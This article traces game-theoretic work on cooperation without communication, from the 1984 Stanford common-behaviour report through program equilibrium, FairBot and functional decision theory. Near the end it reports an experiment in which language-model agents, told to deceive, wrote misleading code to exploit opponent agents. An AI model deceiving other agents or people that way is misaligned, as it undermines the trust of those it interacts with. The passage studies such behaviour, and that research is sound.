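Taking the dollars is the dominant choice, because they are worth a hundred times as much as the cents in either column. But the dominance theorem requires independent behaviour, and the alien's move depends on the player's procedure. If the alien predicts correctly, the player gets $1 by taking the dollars and $10 by taking the cents. A procedure that takes the dollars is therefore irrational.

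Common behaviour wouldn't help here, because the alien and the player have different tasks and the alien doesn't use the player's procedure. Instead, the alien's predictions explain how its behaviour depends on the player's procedure.

But such accounts can't be combined freely. If two aliens each predict the other, each one's move is defined in terms of the other's, and the definitions can contradict each other. Suppose that the first alien cooperates exactly when he predicts that the second will cooperate, while the second cooperates exactly when he predicts that the first will defect. If the first cooperates, the second defects, so the first must defect after all. If the first defects, the second cooperates, so the first must cooperate. No pair of moves satisfies both definitions, so the two aliens cannot both predict correctly. If both instead copied the move they predicted, the definitions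 would be consistent but would not determine an answer, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both fit. (Computer scientists later found ways for programs to predict each other without this circularity.)

### How identical procedures could arise

Common behaviour avoids the contradiction because two players can each have the same procedure as the other. But it doesn't explain why separate players would end up with the same procedure. Ginsberg proved that the assumption alone can lead them to the same one, provided that they have the same weights and the games are disambiguated.

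In the two-player case, each player assumes that the other will use the same procedure he does, and looks for the procedure with the highest value on that assumption. If both weight the games in the same way, they are solving the same problem. If that problem has only one solution, both find it without reading each other's programs or exchanging messages, and their assumption turns out to be true.

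The accelerator example shows why the solution has to be unique. Suppose the second processor needed 5 units of time, instead of 4, without the accelerator. The total would be 2 + 5 = 7 if the first processor asked for the accelerator and 6 + 1 = 7 if the second did. Both procedures would be equally good, so the processors could settle on different ones and either both ask or both hold back.

This partly answers the objection that nothing links one player's procedure to another's. It explains how players who already accept common behaviour could come to use the same procedure, but it gives a player who assumes independent behaviour no reason to change that assumption.

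Ginsberg's other theorem states that common behaviour is Pareto optimal under the same conditions. No other set of procedures, even one with a different procedure for each player, would raise one player's weighted payoff over all the games without lowering another's. With two players and equal weights for a game and its mirror image, this holds because the best shared procedure already selects the cell with the highest total in every game and gives both players the same value. Giving one player more and the other no less would require a higher total over all the games, which is impossible. The theorem requires disambiguation because, without names, the best shared procedure gives the two robots −1 each, while a pair of different procedures would give them 2 each.

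The theorem is consistent with a player doing badly in some games. For example, the column player who gets 0 in the nearly symmetric prisoner's dilemma is following a Pareto optimal procedure. A player could also gain by being the only one to switch procedures. One who secretly defected against cooperators would gain at their expense, which is consistent with Pareto optimality.

Ginsberg admits that players may not share weights in practice. Agents with different histories can reasonably disagree about which games they are likely to meet. Suppose the first processor expects to be in either position equally often, while the second has mostly had small jobs and expects to be in the second position 70% of the time. By the first processor's weights, the average time is 3 units if the first processor asks and 3.5 if the second does, so the first asks. By the second processor's weights, the averages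 are 3.4 and 2.5, so the second asks too. Because both ask, neither gets the accelerator, even though each has correctly worked out the best shared procedure by its own weights.

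## The same dilemma in superrationality, program equilibrium and later decision theory

Ginsberg's two processors can end up competing for the accelerator because each assumes, without being able to check, that the other uses the same procedure. Some writers argue that rational players must think alike anyway, while others let each player inspect the other. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, is enough to compare these approaches.

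### Arguing that rational players think alike

The 1984 report cites two informal arguments for cooperating, one in Lawrence Davis's article "Prisoners, Paradox, and Rationality" (1977) and the other in Douglas Hofstadter's 1983 columns in *Scientific American*. On this view, each player chooses a single move without seeing how the other thinks, but knows that they are both rational and face the same problem. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the argument to Anatol Rapoport in 1966 and compares the players to two good students who do the same calculation and so reach the same answer. The players will either both cooperate and get 3 or both defect and get 1, so each should cooperate.

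Hofstadter called this superrationality. He described the argument as "a statement of faith that reasoning is universal, at least among rational thinkers" (quoted in *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong), and did not think that one player's choice causes the other's. He thought that two players would share a procedure because they are rational. Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein treated a shared procedure as an extra assumption, which could be false of two rational players.

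In *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, Hofstadter (1983) tested this faith. He wrote to twenty people and asked each to make one choice that would count against all nineteen others, with the payoffs above in dollars. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each cooperator earned 5 × 3 = $15, and each defector earned 6 × 5 + 13 × 1 = $43. If all twenty had cooperated, they would have earned $57 each.

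Hofstadter had chosen people he expected to reason well, so the result is strong evidence that good reasoners don't all reach the same answer. It doesn't settle what a player should do if he is fairly sure that the other will match him. Suppose he thinks the other player will match his choice with probability p, whether he cooperates or defects. Cooperating then earns him 3p on average, and defecting earns him p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. But this calculation treats the player's own choice as evidence about the other's, so someone who assumes independent behaviour will reject it however similar the players are.

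The same column contains a puzzle in which thinking alike is a handicap. A trillionaire offers a billion dollars to one of twenty rational thinkers, but pays only if exactly one of them sends in a claim. If they all reason to the same definite answer, either everyone claims or nobody does, and no one gets the money. They are in a similar position to the two robots that both take the same job. Hofstadter's solution is for each thinker to roll a twenty-sided die and claim only if it lands on one particular number, which produces exactly one claim about 38% of the time.

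### Programs that recognise their copies

In an unpublished 1984 paper, R. Preston McAfee let players inspect each other instead of having to trust each other's reasoning. Howard reached the same result independently and learned of McAfee's paper just before his own went to press. In both papers, each player is a computer program that receives the other's source code before it moves. Howard credits the idea to Ken Binmore, who had imagined players with their Gödel numbers (which encode a program's entire text) written on their foreheads, but who still thought cooperation irrational.

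Howard's program, MIRROR, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. It can't recognise its own text by storing a complete copy, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard therefore divides the text into a set of instructions and the same instructions in quotation marks. MIRROR checks that the first part of the other program's text matches the instructions quoted in its own, and that the rest is the same quotation. Howard wrote a self-recognising program of this kind in 37 lines of BASIC.

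He then imagined a tournament between five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays every other once. His payoffs were slightly different, with 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, or 9 in total. A copy of MIRROR gets 2 from each of the four other copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, or 13 in total.

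Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) turned this idea into a general theory in which players choose programs instead of moves. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player can gain by replacing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copy-checking programs are an equilibrium, in which they cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program detects the difference and defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1.

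This argument avoids the objection to common behaviour, that one player's change of procedure need not change the other's. The other player's program stays the same, as independent behaviour requires, but its move changes because it depends on the first player's source code, which the program reads. However, exchanging source code is a form of communication, so the players no longer meet the "without communication" condition in the title of the 1984 and 1986 texts. They need no promises, and no one has to enforce an agreement, as long as each program really is the one that makes the move.

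The conclusion is also weaker than the 1984 cooperation theorem. Common behaviour rules out mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, while program equilibrium makes cooperation possible but still allows mutual defection. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, because neither player gains by replacing only his own. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what the others can hold him down to, which is 1 in this game. For example, the row player could always cooperate while the column player cooperates half the time, giving them average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. If either player submits a different program, the other's program defects.

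Tennenholtz's programs can also refer to a player's number, so identical programs can act differently. One program could send player 1 to job A and player 2 to job B, which solves the two-robot problem in much the same way as naming the robots.

Copy-checking is fragile because it depends on a program's exact text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, points out that adding a comment to a copy makes the original defect against it, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does. Howard had noticed that a few extra spaces would do the same, dividing the population into groups that cooperate internally and defect against one another. He suggested comparing only the part of each program that handles the prisoner's dilemma, but a stray space in that part would still cause trouble. In the 1984 report, a decision procedure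 is a function, so two differently written programs that always select the same moves have the same procedure, but a copy-checking program would still count them as different.

### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that responds to what its opponent will do rather than to how the opponent's code looks. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

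When FairBot faces another FairBot, this looks circular, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, breaks the circle. It concerns formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument then runs as follows:

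1. Suppose that there is a proof of P.
2. From it, one can derive a proof that the first FairBot cooperates and a proof that the second one does.
3. Each FairBot would find the proof about its opponent and cooperate, so P would be true.
4. The reasoning so far uses only the definition of FairBot, so Peano Arithmetic can carry it out. It therefore proves "if there is a proof of P, then P is true".
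5. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves P.
6. Each FairBot finds its proof, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem lets us drop the supposition in step 1. A similar argument for mutual defection fails because FairBot never searches for a proof of defection. It defects only when it finds no proof of cooperation.

FairBot can search for proofs of any length, but the result also holds for programs that check only proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) expresses the theory of these limited programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

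Two FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different programming languages, and in many cases different formal systems. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that its formal system proves only true statements. Barasz and colleagues see a drawback in FairBot's cooperating with a program that always cooperates, because it earns 3 when it could safely earn 5. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

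Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting an unconditional cooperator, which may sound unattractive, with the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus has "cooperated" in the sense that it could have mutated into something worse but hasn't. Nobody thinks the person should reward it by infecting their friends. The example shows that a move labelled "cooperate" doesn't always earn a reward, though it is less relevant to an opponent whose welfare matters.

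No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. FairBot and PrudentBot also don't show how to choose between several equally good plans, the difficulty that defeated the 1984 cooperation theorem. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" when asked whether intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, because their result requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and computations that may be impractically long.

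### Cooperation by simulation

A program can run its opponent's program to see what it does, which seems simpler than proving something about it. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this problem with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

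Suppose ε is 0.1. When the program meets its copy, each level of simulation has a 10% chance of ending the chain, so the chain has ten levels on average and goes beyond fifty only about 0.5% of the time. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate and get 3.

Against an opponent that always defects, this program cooperates 10% of the time, so the opponent gets 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 on average. This is more than 1 but well below the 3 it would get by cooperating. An opponent that cooperates at random half the time does better, but still gets only about 2.4. With these payoffs, an opponent can't gain by switching programs as long as ε is at most one third. If ε were larger, it could gain by occasionally defecting.

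Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs of this type treat opponents that behave identically in the same way, so differences in comments or programming style do no harm. Oesterheld also showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that a program relying on simulation and one relying on proof can cooperate with each other.

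The table gives each program's average payoff against four opponents. The proof-based programs have enough time to find the proofs they need, and ε is 0.1:

| Program | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defects** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Copy-checker** | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
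| **Simulator** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

### Choosing the output of a function

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in a paper of 2017, does not require players to read each other's code. It applies to a single agent who has beliefs about how others make decisions. The agent regards its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best result, wherever that function is at work. If F is the function and g is the problem, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

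expected payoff, supposing that F(g) = a.

If the agent knows that its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma also uses F, it reasons that both players will cooperate if F(g) is "cooperate", for a payoff of 3 each, and both will defect if F(g) is "defect", for a payoff of 1 each. It therefore cooperates. If the opponent always defects or always cooperates, its move doesn't depend on F, so the agent defects.

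Common behaviour and functional decision theory give the same answer when the players are alike, but functional decision theory also covers players with different tasks. In Ginsberg's envelope problem, the alien predicts the player's choice by working out what F will select. Under functional decision theory, supposing that F selects something else also changes the alien's prediction, so the player takes the cents.

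The theory also offers a reply to the objection that two procedures are like two copies of a book, in that either can be changed without changing the other. Two working calculators that multiply 6 by 7 are separate machines, but it makes little sense to suppose that one gives 42 and the other 41. Similarly, an agent that asks what F should select is asking about every place where F runs.

Under this reply, all but one of the agent's suppositions are mathematically impossible, because F has only one output for a given problem. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no complete account of how to reason about such suppositions. William MacAskill raised another difficulty in 2019 with the example of a calculator that puts a minus sign in front of positive answers and leaves it off negative ones. Whether it computes the same function as an ordinary calculator seems to depend on how people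 interpret its display. If so, whether two agents share a decision function, and therefore whether they should cooperate, may also depend on interpretation. The 1984 report avoids this problem by stipulating that the players' procedures are the same.

### Partial similarity and language models

Real players are rarely identical or completely transparent to each other. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and four co-authors let each player see only one number, which measures how similar the two players' policies are. They proved this is enough to support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to source code.

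Duclaux and colleagues considered cases between full transparency and none. Each program receives probabilities for which program its opponent might be, and a designer decides how informative these are. If they are uninformative, the players are back in the ordinary game, where defection is dominant. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged in a simulated population where successful programs spread. So for players who start from independent behaviour, cooperation depends on learning something about the other program.

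Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can use such information. They gave models the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models are much better at programming than these 2025 models.

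They then had copies of another model, Kimi-K2, write programs that played the repeated game against each other with the usual payoffs. Each program could read its opponent's code. A match lasted ten rounds, after which each agent could study the other's program and write a new one. The agents did this ten times in each of ten runs. Some agents had instructions simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

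The agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead. All the agents ran on the same model, but this did not give them the same decision procedure. A designer who wants to rely on common behaviour would have to control the agents' instructions as well as the model.

The experiment is less informative about cooperation in a single encounter, because over ten rounds a program can reward cooperation and punish defection without examining any code. The agents' programs increasingly did this. They used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when many settled on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a changing population, it could settle on either the non-deceptive or the deceptive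 agents. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the agents that simply maximised their payoff came to dominate.

### An earlier parallel

The Stanford texts do not appear to have influenced this later work, despite the resemblance. Howard, Tennenholtz, Barasz and colleagues, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not cite the 1986 paper. Tennenholtz's omission is the most striking, because he wrote *Program Equilibrium* while working in Stanford's computer science department, where Genesereth had been on the faculty. He credits his main idea to John von Neumann, who described in 1945 how a computer program can serve both as instructions and as a file for other programs to read. Barasz and colleagues trace their idea through Rapoport, Hofstadter, Binmore, McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz, and say that alternatives to standard decision theory inspired their work.

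Without a citation or acknowledgement, the 1984 and 1986 texts are best described as an earlier parallel to program equilibrium, though an omission can't prove that a writer had never seen the paper. McAfee wrote his paper on programs that recognise themselves in 1984, the year of the first Stanford report.
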